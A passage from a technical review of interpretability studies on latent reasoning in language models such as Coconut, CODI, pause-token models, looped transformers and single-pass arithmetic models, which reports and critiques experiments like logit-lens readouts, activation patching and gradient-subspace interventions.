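| 5 | 15.8 / 1.3 | 69.1 / 44.1 | 39.4 / 43.6 |

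Latent steps leave many more continuations open than written ones, and the correct answer is more often among them. But the most common answer is usually less accurate than with written steps, so the wider range does not help the model settle on the right one. The number of next steps falls after the second latent step, which counts against a true breadth-first search by Cui and colleagues' criterion. But in arithmetic, each step brings a solution closer to a single number, so a decline would be expected even without search.

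A model can learn to depend on its latent thoughts without direct supervision of each one. Cui and colleagues made two changes to Coconut's training on ProsQA. They kept examples from earlier stages in later ones, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step instead of the rest of the solution and the answer. With both changes, the model solved 93.6% of the problems without noise and 4.4% with it. With either change alone, it still solved more than 93% with noise.

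Like the 13.8% in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two-layer model, 4.4% is so far below chance that many answers may have named neither category. The same problem affects the test on written reasoning, where noise in the last token before the answer reduced GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA from 81.0% to 0%. The modified Coconut clearly became more sensitive to its latent input, but the noise test can't show whether it had learned to search the graph in its latent thoughts. To find out, an experimenter would need to replace those thoughts with valid ones from a problem with a different answer.

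## Whether the patterns survive in control models

Unlike an ordinary language model, Coconut and CODI feed vectors back into the model, add positions before the answer and learn from worked solutions in an unusual way. Any of these differences could produce the patterns researchers have found in latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues therefore trained control models without the feedback or on a different schedule, and found many of the same patterns.

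### The four controls

The most important control is a pause-token model like the one Hao and colleagues trained, which keeps Coconut's schedule but replaces the fed-back hidden states with learned embeddings. Later positions can still use earlier ones through attention, but unlike in Coconut, the top layer's output at one position can't feed into the bottom layer at the next.

The second control is a perturbed Coconut, which keeps the feedback but disrupts the schedule. It trains on the current stage in 70% of training steps and on a different stage in the other 30%. The last two controls are the plain pretrained model and a model trained to write out its reasoning steps. Neither learned to use latent thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues inserted thought positions into the input and used these two models only to test the readouts.

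Aswal and colleagues trained separate models for ProsQA and GSM8K-Aug, first from GPT-2 small and then from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The controls are not perfectly matched. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 pause-token model trained for 50 epochs, like Coconut, but with half the batch size, so it made about twice as many updates. The confidence intervals account for the sampling of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

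### The search pattern without feedback

Aswal and colleagues repeated the analysis behind Coconut's search tree on the whole ProsQA test set. After one thought, the candidates are the nodes one edge from the start. After two, they are the nodes two edges away, and so on.

The table shows the GPT-2 results. The first number in each cell is the entropy over the candidates, scaled so that 0 means one candidate has all the probability and 1 means all candidates are equally probable. The second is the percentage of problems in which the top candidate leads to the target.

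| Thoughts | Pause tokens | Coconut | Perturbed Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 / 64.9 | 0.47 / 65.1 | 0.46 / 90.7 |
| 2 | 0.48 / 71.6 | 0.48 / 63.2 | 0.32 / 89.1 |
| 3 | 0.23 / 88.6 | 0.26 / 85.2 | 0.37 / 86.6 |
| 4 | 0.13 / 97.3 | 0.14 / 92.9 | 0.38 / 70.9 |

Coconut starts without singling out a branch and converges on the correct one, as a search would. The pause-token model shows the same pattern without feedback. The perturbed Coconut model, which does have feedback, gets worse with each thought. In Llama, the pause-token model again matches Coconut, but the perturbed model doesn't show this decline, so the evidence for it comes from a single GPT-2 model.

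The probabilities raise a further doubt. After one thought, GPT-2 Coconut gives the candidates a combined probability of 0.00 to two decimal places, so its entropy of 0.47 describes only how it divides this tiny amount. The perturbed Coconut gives them 0.97, of which 0.85 goes to nodes that lead to the target, so competing wrong branches get little weight. Even plain GPT-2's top-ranked node leads to the target in 68.8% of problems, slightly more often than Coconut's.

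The training schedule may explain these differences. Ordinary Coconut finishes its training on problems with no written steps, so it may lose the ability to continue in text after a single thought. The perturbed Coconut is still trained to do this. The original Coconut analysis that varied the number of thoughts also used a model trained with stages mixed at a rate of 0.3, so the perturbed model is closer than the standard one to the model behind the original search tree. If this explanation is right, the curves partly reflect which formats each model was recently trained on, and neither the rise nor the reversal is much evidence about search.

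### Readable results in arithmetic

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens at every thought position and checked whether the decoded tokens included an intermediate result from the reference solution. The table compares this hit rate with the percentage of problems each model solves.

| Model | GPT-2, hit rate | GPT-2, solved | Llama, hit rate | Llama, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
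| Plain model | 0.4 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 7.7 |
| Written steps | 28.2 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| Pause tokens | 62.1 | 26.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 |
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 42.1 | 30.8 | 9.0 | 51.7 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 30.2 | 44.6 |

With GPT-2, the pause-token model has a much higher hit rate than CODI but solves far fewer problems. With Llama, the perturbed Coconut has the lowest hit rate and the highest accuracy of the latent models. Plain Llama, which was not trained on latent thoughts, matches CODI's hit rate. Readable results therefore don't reliably indicate whether a model has feedback or how well it solves problems.

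The alternation between readable and unreadable thoughts also appears outside CODI. In CODI with GPT-2, the hit rate at the first four positions is 75.1%, 0.5%, 73.0% and 0.4%. The model that writes its steps also alternates, but less sharply, at 51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6% and 10.3%. Coconut alternates in the opposite order, while the pause-token model stays near 60%. So CODI's training is not the only possible source of alternation, though the controls don't explain why its pattern is much sharper. With Llama, CODI loses the strict alternation, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's findings.

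Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts form an ordered scratchpad, with the first result in the first thought, the second in the second, and so on. CODI with GPT-2 matches this order in 63.9% of problems at the first position, 15.3% at the third and 3.2% at the fifth. They conclude that there is no ordered scratchpad. But a model that stored its results in order, using every other thought, would also fail this test, and many problems have no fourth or fifth step to match.

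One test of superposition in arithmetic counts how often a single thought decodes to at least two different intermediate results. With GPT-2, the rate is 10.7% for Coconut, 12.6% for CODI and 23.1% for the pause-token model. These low rates provide little support for superposition, but the test can't rule it out. Two results from the same solution are successive steps on one path, not competing paths. The path count used for Latent-SFT compares different solutions, but it has no comparable control.

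### Accuracy without the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts when testing the models. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | GPT-2, graph task | GPT-2, arithmetic | Llama, graph task | Llama, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
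| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |

On the graph task, only the perturbed GPT-2 Coconut loses a noticeable amount. On arithmetic, most models lose a lot, including the Llama pause-token model, which loses 22.8 percentage points even though it doesn't feed hidden states back. A large loss therefore doesn't show that a model was using fed-back hidden states.

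The perturbed GPT-2 Coconut does better at arithmetic without its thoughts, solving 184 problems only without them and 74 only with them. Aswal and colleagues take this as a sign that dividing thoughts into used and bypassed is too simple.

A change in how the model answers could also explain the gain. Hao and colleagues expect a Coconut model with fewer thoughts to write the remaining steps as text, so with no thoughts it would write the whole solution. The perturbed model has kept training on other stages, so it may still be able to do this. It scores 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of the model trained to write its steps. With Llama, the scores are 49.4% and 53.3%.

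Removing the latent thoughts may leave ordinary Coconut in an unfamiliar format, because it last practised writing complete solutions before its latent training began. Its 7.7% is well below the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately. The perturbed model may instead write out its reasoning when the thoughts are removed. Counting how often each model writes steps after the removal would test this.

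### Tracing the source of an answer

Aswal and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the thoughts, when present, affect the answer. In the corrupted run, they gave the model a different question with a different answer and restored vectors from the original run one layer at a time. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

On the graph task, restoring all the question positions in GPT-2 Coconut gives a recovery of about 0.90, while restoring all the thoughts gives 0.07. For the perturbed Coconut, the figures are 0.88 and 0.02. These values and those in the next table are calculated from the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues report. The high value for the question is expected because restoring it in an early layer largely undoes the corruption. The low value for the thoughts is more informative because it shows that the restored thoughts can't override a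 different question.

In arithmetic, the thoughts have much more influence:

| GPT-2 model | Question restored | All thoughts restored |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Coconut | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CODI | 0.60 | 0.48 |

In both Coconut models, the thoughts restore more of the original output than the question does. Aswal and colleagues report the same for CODI, but in these averages the question restores more. With Llama, Aswal and colleagues found strong recovery from the thoughts only in CODI.

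Restoring a single thought in GPT-2 Coconut recovers about 0.4 at each of the first three positions and 0.07 at the sixth. Restoring an early thought also affects the later thoughts computed from it, whereas only the answer follows the sixth, so this difference doesn't show that the early thoughts themselves contribute most to the answer.

### Finding the directions that matter

A thought might have little overall influence because only a small part of it matters. Aswal and colleagues looked for that part with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a thought shows which small changes would most affect the probability of the correct answer. For each thought position, they collected the gradients from all problems in a matrix, used singular value decomposition to find the main directions, and kept enough directions to capture 95% of the gradients' total squared size.

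These directions form the gradient subspace. Each thought h then splits into a part inside the subspace, h_B, and the rest. The intervention changes only the inside part:

new thought = h + (α − 1) · h_B

Setting α = 0 removes the part, α = 1 leaves it unchanged, and α = 100 makes it 100 times as large. For comparison, Aswal and colleagues did the same with an equal number of random directions. In GPT-2 Coconut, the subspace has about 12 of 768 dimensions on the graph task and 127 on arithmetic. The table shows the GPT-2 results on arithmetic in percent.

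| Model | Solved normally | Solved without gradient / random part | Answers changed at α = 100, gradient / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 23.6 / 26.4 | 57.4 / 48.1 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 9.2 / 34.6 | 85.7 / 85.4 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 30.8 | 9.9 / 28.9 | 92.5 / 99.7 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 35.7 / 41.6 | 40.0 / 94.4 |

Removing the gradient part from Coconut's thoughts lowers accuracy almost as much as removing the thoughts altogether, while removing a random part lowers it by only 1.1 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the gradient part makes up about 37% of a thought's length and a random subspace with as many dimensions would capture about 41%. This is good evidence that most of the thoughts' effect on accuracy in this model comes from a small share of their dimensions.

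Amplification on arithmetic is much less informative. In CODI, random directions change 94.4% of the answers and gradient directions only 40.0%, although Aswal and colleagues call the two effects comparable. Amplification at this strength may simply disrupt the model.

The localisation also fails for Coconut with Llama. The gradient part accounts for about 57% of a thought's length, yet removing it lowers arithmetic accuracy only from 33.2% to 31.3%. Removing the thoughts altogether lowers accuracy by 21.2 points. Most of that loss may come from the missing positions rather than from missing information, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that replacing a Llama Coconut's thoughts with average ones lowered accuracy by only 5.8 points. For CODI with Llama, removing the gradient part has a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 44.4% to 11.3%.

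### Graded influence

On the graph task, removing the gradient part has almost no effect on accuracy, but amplifying it at α = 100 changes 34.4% of GPT-2 Coconut's answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. For the pause-token model, the figures are 49.4% and 1.1%. Amplifying either kind of direction has little effect on CODI's answers but changes nearly all of the perturbed Coconut's.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts influence the answer to varying degrees. They criticize earlier work, including papers by Zhang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, for treating the thoughts as either used or bypassed. They argue that researchers should instead measure how strongly the thoughts affect the answer and in which directions.

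For Coconut, the comparison with random directions is stronger than it first appears. On the graph task, the gradient part is only 2.6% of a thought's length, so at α = 100 it grows to 2.6 times the length of the original thought. A random part would typically grow to about 12 times the thought's length, yet it changes far fewer answers. In the pause-token model, the gradient part grows larger than a random part, to about 35 times the thought's length compared with about 15 times.

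A direction that changes answers when amplified is not necessarily one the model uses. GPT-2 Coconut changes only 0.2% of its answers at α = 10 and 2.4% at α = 25. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions can push a model outside its normal range, and that influence on behaviour is necessary but not sufficient to establish a mechanism. Patching at normal strength gives more relevant evidence. When they patched the outputs of the attention layers separately, the thoughts had a small but measurable effect on the graph task.

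The evidence clearly supports the claim that the effect of latent thoughts varies across tasks and models, from almost none to most of a model's accuracy. There is much weaker evidence that Coconut makes some use of its thoughts on the graph task under normal conditions.

### How much the thoughts change

Aswal and colleagues also asked whether influential thoughts change more from step to step. They used R² to measure how well a copy of the previous thought predicts each thought. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is as good as always predicting the average thought, and a negative value is worse than that.

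| Model | GPT-2, graph task | GPT-2, arithmetic | Llama, graph task | Llama, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 0.999 | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.432 |
| Coconut | 0.992 | −0.658 | 0.887 | 0.965 |
| Perturbed Coconut | −0.646 | −0.713 | 0.776 | 0.398 |
| CODI | 0.813 | −0.683 | −2.086 | −0.488 |

With GPT-2, Coconut's thoughts barely change from step to step on the graph task, which it can do without them, but change a great deal on arithmetic, where it needs them. The gradient subspace also changes less on the graph task, with an overlap between neighbouring steps of 0.97, compared with 0.51 on arithmetic (1 means identical subspaces). Within the subspace, a small neural network can predict the next thought on the graph task better than copying the current one, so even the nearly static thoughts contain a small part that changes in a regular way.

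Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that in the Llama family, how much the thoughts change no longer tracks how much influence they have. Coconut's thoughts are almost static on arithmetic, yet removing them lowers the score by 21.2 points. CODI's thoughts change greatly on the graph task, but removing them doesn't lower the score.

Latent thoughts can also change from step to step in almost the same way whatever the problem is. In the perturbed GPT-2 Coconut, step number explains 99.1% of the variation among thoughts on the graph task, and differences between problems explain 0.4%.

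### What the controls can rule out

The search pattern also appears in the pause-token model, which has no feedback, so the pattern alone isn't evidence that feedback produces search, even if the pause-token model is also searching. But the controls don't show that Coconut's pattern is meaningless, because two models can produce the same pattern in different ways.

*Catch Your Breath* (2025) explains that pause tokens make a model's computation wider by adding input positions, whereas looping makes it deeper. If the 12-layer GPT-2 completes the graph search while reading the question, it could make the result available at the thought positions, whether they contain pause tokens or hidden states. The patching results fit this, since almost all the influence on the graph task comes from the question.

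Aswal and colleagues tested only pretrained models, but the best evidence for superposition comes from two-layer models trained from scratch. Their results therefore count against superposition as an explanation of fine-tuned Coconut's success, but not against superposition in the small models. A more decisive comparison would use the small models, because they cannot fit as many steps into one pass.

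Their accuracy figures also give some evidence that feedback helps. On arithmetic with GPT-2, Coconut solves 35.7% of problems and the pause-token model solves 26.4%. With Llama, the figures are 33.2% and 26.8%. This advantage would make sense if arithmetic needs more sequential steps than the graph task. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which filler tokens helped mainly with problems that a model can solve in parallel. But the comparison rests on one trained model of each kind.

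Aswal and colleagues list further limits. Their models are small and use six latent thoughts, and their method finds only linear subspaces. Because they trained models separately for each task, it is hard to tell the effect of the task from that of the training. They studied only fully trained models, so they can't tell when the patterns appear or whether the models rely on their latent thoughts earlier in training.

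*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) begins to address this last point by following Coconut through its training stages. Its experiments start from a model that still writes every step and test two changes to standard training, replaying earlier stages and giving each latent thought the step it replaces as a target. When the model reasoned entirely in latent thoughts, the runs with targets showed a clear gain, but replay alone did not. Mixing in earlier stages, as in the perturbed Coconut, may therefore do more to preserve a model's ability to write its steps than to improve its latent reasoning.

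## Evidence from looped models and from answers given in a single pass

A language model can reason without writing out its steps or using latent thoughts, either by running the same layers several times before it produces each token or by working out an answer in a single pass. If compression, shortcuts and superposition are general features of hidden reasoning, they should appear in these models as well as in Coconut and CODI.

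### Looped transformers

A looped, or depth-recurrent, transformer sends the vectors at every position through the same stack of layers several times. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with Coconut, which adds each thought to the sequence as a new position. Looping adds depth without lengthening the sequence, so researchers have no latent thoughts to delete. They instead compare the state at one position from loop to loop.

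Most of the studies use two models pretrained on ordinary text, Huginn and Ouro. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. The first two layers run once, the next four form the loop, and the last two, called the coda, prepare the output. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the processed question again on each pass. Ouro, the subject of *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), repeats its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times, and its training rewards correct predictions after every loop.

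### Intermediate results in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested Huginn on problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told it to answer immediately and ran it for 16 loops. It solved only 19% of about 2,000 problems.

They decoded the state after each layer with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which first runs the state through the two coda layers. The two lenses often gave different results for the same vector. After the loop's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships" in one example, while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "answer".

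If we used only the logit lens, the numbers would seem to vanish at every fourth layer and then return, much as readable results appear and disappear in CODI's thoughts with GPT-2.

Lu and colleagues then checked whether intermediate results appear before answers. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should favour 6 before 7. They used 67 correctly answered problems whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. The intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the rankings during the first few loops, with the answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the order reversed around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues do not explain. They conclude that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but do not rule it out.

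The test's baseline was the word "the", which any digit should outrank once the model expects a number, so the rise of 6 in the rankings doesn't show that Huginn computed it. A digit unrelated to the problem would be a better baseline. The lack of a delay is also weak evidence against step-by-step computation, because the rankings come from one layer per loop and Huginn could perform both operations within a single loop.

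The accuracy results are clearer. On GSM8K, Huginn solved 3.1% of the problems with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under flexible scoring. Extra loops therefore did not replace written steps in this model. However, unlike Coconut and CODI, Huginn was not trained to move worked solutions into its hidden states.

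The Jacobian lens recovers more. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applies it to loops by treating each use of a layer as a separate layer. One prompt asks for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", so the model has to work out that the country is Italy. In Ouro, the lens could recover Italy within a loop, but its linear map could not carry the concept into the next loop. The next loop still represented Italy, so the model seems to rebuild the concept each time.

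Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training. Each loop must end in a state that the output matrix can decode, so the model converts its content into a token-like form and the next loop converts it back. Huginn has no such requirement and keeps concepts available across all 16 loops, apparently by continually recomputing them from the question. When the vectors were changed along directions found with the lens, both models' answers changed as predicted. Looped models can therefore represent and use concepts they don't write out, even though Lu and colleagues found little sign of ordered steps in arithmetic.

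### Fixed points and repeated stages

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared Huginn, Ouro, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping after pretraining. It measured how far each layer's output was from the same layer's output in the 128th loop, using 256 GSM8K problems.

In every model except Ouro, this distance shrank quickly. The state approached a fixed point, where another loop leaves it almost unchanged. Each layer has its own fixed point, so the state follows the same cycle in every loop. Blayney and colleagues also prove that attention patterns must settle as the states do, because every loop uses the same weights.

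Within each loop, the models usually repeat the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once over its whole depth. Attention mixes information between positions, the middle layers form the representations most useful to probes, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token. Ouro also shows these stages, up to the number of loops used in its training. Huginn is a partial exception, because its mixing pattern did not match that of any ordinary model in the comparison. Probes for answers to multiple-choice science questions improved over about the first ten of Huginn's loops and then levelled off.

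Blayney and colleagues tested the role of stability with small versions of Parcae. In simplified notation, the state changes according to

new state = ρ · old state + input from the question + nonlinear part.

They trained models with different values of ρ and at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed the same in later loops and prediction quality held steady. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse. This is good evidence that stability lets a model run for more loops than in training, but not that the additional loops do useful reasoning.

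Once a model reaches a fixed point, more loops can't carry out more steps, which fits Huginn's flat GSM8K scores. Any sequence of steps would have to happen before the state settles. The attention maps could easily miss such a sequence because they average over all heads and problems, so a few heads that attend to something different in each loop would barely change them.

### A two-hop question answered across loops

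Mu and Wang (2026) looked for this kind of change in Ouro in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*. They described scenes with four people, four boxes and four colours, then asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where the box is the bridge between the person and the colour. After one loop, the models answered nearly all one-hop questions correctly, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model got only 58.3% of the two-hop questions right and the 2.6-billion-parameter model 65.3%. After three loops, their two-hop scores rose to 93.8% and 99.5%.

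In attention, a vector called the query determines what information a position takes from elsewhere in the text. Mu and Wang copied the queries at the final position from loop 3 into loop 1, layer by layer, leaving all earlier positions unchanged. In the two models, this corrected 89.8% and 96.9% of the answers that were wrong after loop 1 but right after loop 3. Queries copied from another question corrected only 23.7% and 20.6%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

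They then moved queries between scenes in which the same person has different boxes. If Bob has box D in the first scene, which supplies the queries, the models most often answered with the colour of box D in the receiving scene (45.0% and 48.0% of cases) and gave the first scene's answer in only 13.3% and 8.2%. The queries therefore mostly determine where the model looks next and do not supply a finished answer. In the larger model, 34.8% of the answers instead matched the colour on the line where the first scene's answer had stood, so position also affects the answer.

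This is causal evidence that a later loop can use a bridge, as CODI does in two-hop arithmetic, but it doesn't show where the model computes the bridge. The effect also depends on the task. With natural questions, Mu and Wang found a smaller correction in the larger model and none in the smaller one, and swapping queries did not redirect the answers.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tested longer chains by training a two-layer block to follow eight edges through a graph, with either eight or six loops and feedback only on the final node. Readouts after each loop showed several different routes to the same answer. The six-loop model cannot follow only one edge per loop, but this is not necessarily compression in the mechanistic sense. Each loop has two layers, so the model might compute intermediate nodes inside a loop, where these readouts would miss them.

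### Arithmetic in a single pass

A model that answers immediately must do all its computation in one pass through its layers. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23. For example, given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, the model had to find c.

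When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved all the problems of familiar length, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. Lin and colleagues used activation patching to find out how. When they changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the second result the same, the effect of patching faded after the second step. Later steps therefore depended on that result and not on the numbers that had produced it. When they prevented each position from attending to the previous step, the model could no longer solve the problems.

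A second model, trained on equations in shuffled order, did much worse. The table shows its percentage accuracy on problems in forward order, grouped by the number of equations that subtract a variable, as in b = 3 − a.

| Steps | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If no equation subtracts a variable, a model can add up the numbers with their signs in any order, for example 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without computing a or b. An equation such as b = 3 − a reverses the sign of everything that went into a, so simple addition fails. With two or more such equations, this model's accuracy on five-step problems is about the 4% expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues conclude that it relies on the shortcut. Subtracting a variable isn't inherently difficult, since the first model's accuracy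 on seven-step problems hardly depended on it.

Four large language models from 2024 showed a similar weakness when they had to answer without writing steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on three-step problems to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. This suggests the same shortcut, but Lin and colleagues did not look inside these models. Their title also claims more than their results support, because the model trained on ordered equations did compute the intermediate results. They use "shortcut" more broadly, to include that model's dependence on a fixed order.

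### Two-hop facts without the obvious shortcuts

Models can also take shortcuts on factual questions. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could reason in two hops, from Johansson to 1984 and then to the United States, or it could associate an American actress with her country. The earlier paper *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second.

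Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset that excludes such associations as far as possible. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed questions whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the subject, and scored each model only on questions for which it gave both underlying facts correctly when asked for them separately. They tested 41 models on the resulting 7,232 questions.

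GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly when it answered directly and 92.8% when it wrote out its steps. Its direct score was 84.5% when the bridge was a country but 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the questions use years, so the overall direct score mostly reflects that type. The country result is strong evidence that a model can combine facts in a single pass, though it is based on at most 166 questions. Average scores were about three times as high on a comparable dataset without these precautions, so shortcuts can seriously inflate estimates of hidden reasoning.

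Yang and colleagues also decoded hidden states in Mistral 7B by inserting them into other prompts. The bridge appeared more often for countries than for years. This matches the difference in accuracy but doesn't prove that the model used the bridge.

The large gap between direct and written answers has more than one possible cause. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that written steps change both the visible text and the amount of computation. A model that writes "1984" gets several extra passes as well as a token that names the bridge. Giving it the same number of passes with uninformative tokens would help separate the two effects.

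### Do similar activation sizes mean similar reasoning?

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether hidden reasoning is a compressed form of written reasoning. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 GSM8K problems, once with its standard prompt and once with examples of short written solutions. For each prompt, they measured the average length of the hidden vectors at each layer, then compared the two layer-by-layer profiles by cosine similarity.

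Sahoo and colleagues decided in advance that compression would require a similarity of at least 0.7 in at least 75% of the problems. Only about 20% of the problems reached 0.7, and the average similarity was 0.43. They conclude that hidden reasoning mostly uses strategies other than compression.

Magnitude profiles cannot support that conclusion. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5 but point in different directions, and a model could encode different intermediate results in them, so similar profiles wouldn't show that the calculations match. Different profiles wouldn't show that the calculations differ either, because the measure averages over all positions and the prompts contain different text. The standard prompt also doesn't isolate hidden reasoning, since it leaves the model free to write steps.

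The reported similarities are also hard to reconcile with the published formula. Lengths are positive, and Sahoo and colleagues report that they stay low until about layer 19 and then rise steeply, so two such profiles should have a similarity close to 1. Even a flat profile would score 0.57 against one that is zero until layer 19 and constant for the remaining nine of 28 layers.

Their count of "reasoning hops" has a simpler flaw. They define a hop as a layer whose change in magnitude is in the top quarter of all changes. A model with 28 layers has 27 changes, so the method finds seven hops in every problem, whether it takes two steps or eight. They found exactly seven with and without written reasoning, in both model sizes.

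### Which findings recur

The clearest recurring finding is that models use intermediate results on short problems, which interventions support in CODI, Ouro and the single-pass model trained on ordered equations. Models also take shortcuts, but of different kinds. Some bypass the intermediate results by adding signed numbers in any order or by associating a person directly with a country, whereas fine-tuned Coconut may find the answer by searching the graph while it reads the question. Researchers can test whether the answer stays the same without latent thoughts only in models that have them, mainly Coconut and CODI.

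Compression has much less support outside CODI. The late bottleneck, in which only the last bridge states remain readable, has been found only in CODI. The single-pass model trained on ordered equations is a partial counterexample, because it passed results from step to step even though every addition and subtraction in its task is reversible. It had 12 layers and could store each result next to the equation that produced it, so its difference from CODI may come from the architecture or the format.

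None of these experiments on looped and single-pass models tests whether one vector holds several competing paths. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* proves that a simplified looped transformer can solve graph reachability in a number of loops that grows logarithmically with the graph's diameter. Like the proofs for Coconut, this proof doesn't show that training finds such a solution.

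## How the latent state moves from step to step

Blayney and colleagues found that most looped models settle towards a fixed point. Duraipandian and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in latent thoughts by treating the thoughts as points on a path and measuring the movement along it. They described the path's shape but did not connect it to the steps of a solution.

The four models tested were GPT-2 small versions of Coconut and CODI, each with and without SIM-CoT, all released by other researchers. Each model produced six latent thoughts for each of the 8,792 problems in GSM8K, the school arithmetic dataset that GSM8K-Aug enlarges. Only 1,319 of these are test problems, so the models had probably seen most of the problems, or close variants, during training.

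### SIM-CoT and the collapse of latent thoughts

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, designed their method to fix a failure in Coconut's training. On GSM8K-Aug, accuracy generally rose as they went from one pair of thoughts to four, but it fell to 12.5% in a run with five pairs. The logit lens then found mostly numbers in the thoughts and almost no operators, such as + and −. The thoughts had also become nearly identical:

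| Coconut model | Average distance between thoughts | Average distance to the centre of the token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| 2 pairs | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| 4 pairs | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5 pairs, normal run | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5 pairs, failed run | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| 5 pairs, with SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

Wei and colleagues blame the collapse on a lack of supervision for individual steps. SIM-CoT's decoder, a second language model, supplies it. In the problem about the 600 employees, the decoder would have to write 600 × 30 / 100 = 180 from the first latent thought without seeing the question. The total loss is

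L = λ_step · L_step + λ_lm · L_answer.

L_step measures the decoder's errors on the written steps, and L_answer measures the main model's errors on the answer. Training adjusts both the main model and the decoder to reduce L_step, so the main model learns to put the content of each step into the corresponding thought. The decoder isn't needed after training, so SIM-CoT adds no computation when the model answers questions.

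With GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8% and CODI's from 42.0% to 42.6%. It also kept Coconut's training stable with up to 16 thoughts. These results support the idea that step supervision prevents collapse, but not the idea that similar vectors cause the low accuracy. A model might produce similar vectors because it failed to learn to use its thoughts. Distance between vectors is also a limited measure of their content, since random vectors can be far apart without encoding any reasoning.

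### Four measures of movement

Let z₁ to z₆ be the six latent thoughts. Duraipandian and colleagues define the size of each step as the distance between neighbouring thoughts:

dₜ = ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖

Arc length is the total distance travelled, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅. Direction consistency is the cosine of the angle between one step and the next. It is 1 if the path continues straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses.

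Their stability measure compares the size of each step with that of the previous one:

λₜ = log(dₜ / dₜ₋₁)

Suppose three steps have sizes 10, 12 and 6. The first value is log(12/10) = 0.18, which indicates expansion, and the second is log(6/12) = −0.69, which indicates contraction. They add up to −0.51, or log(6/10). The sum always equals the log of the ratio of the last step size to the first, because the step sizes in between cancel. A large positive value in the middle of a path therefore doesn't imply that the steps grow overall.

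Duraipandian and colleagues call this measure a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity, which describes how quickly two nearby starting points move apart. The two measures agree for a simple rule such as "multiply the state by a and add a constant", because each update multiplies both the step size and the gap between two runs by a. In Coconut and CODI, each thought depends on the question and all earlier thoughts, so the steps can grow or shrink even if the gap between two runs stays the same.

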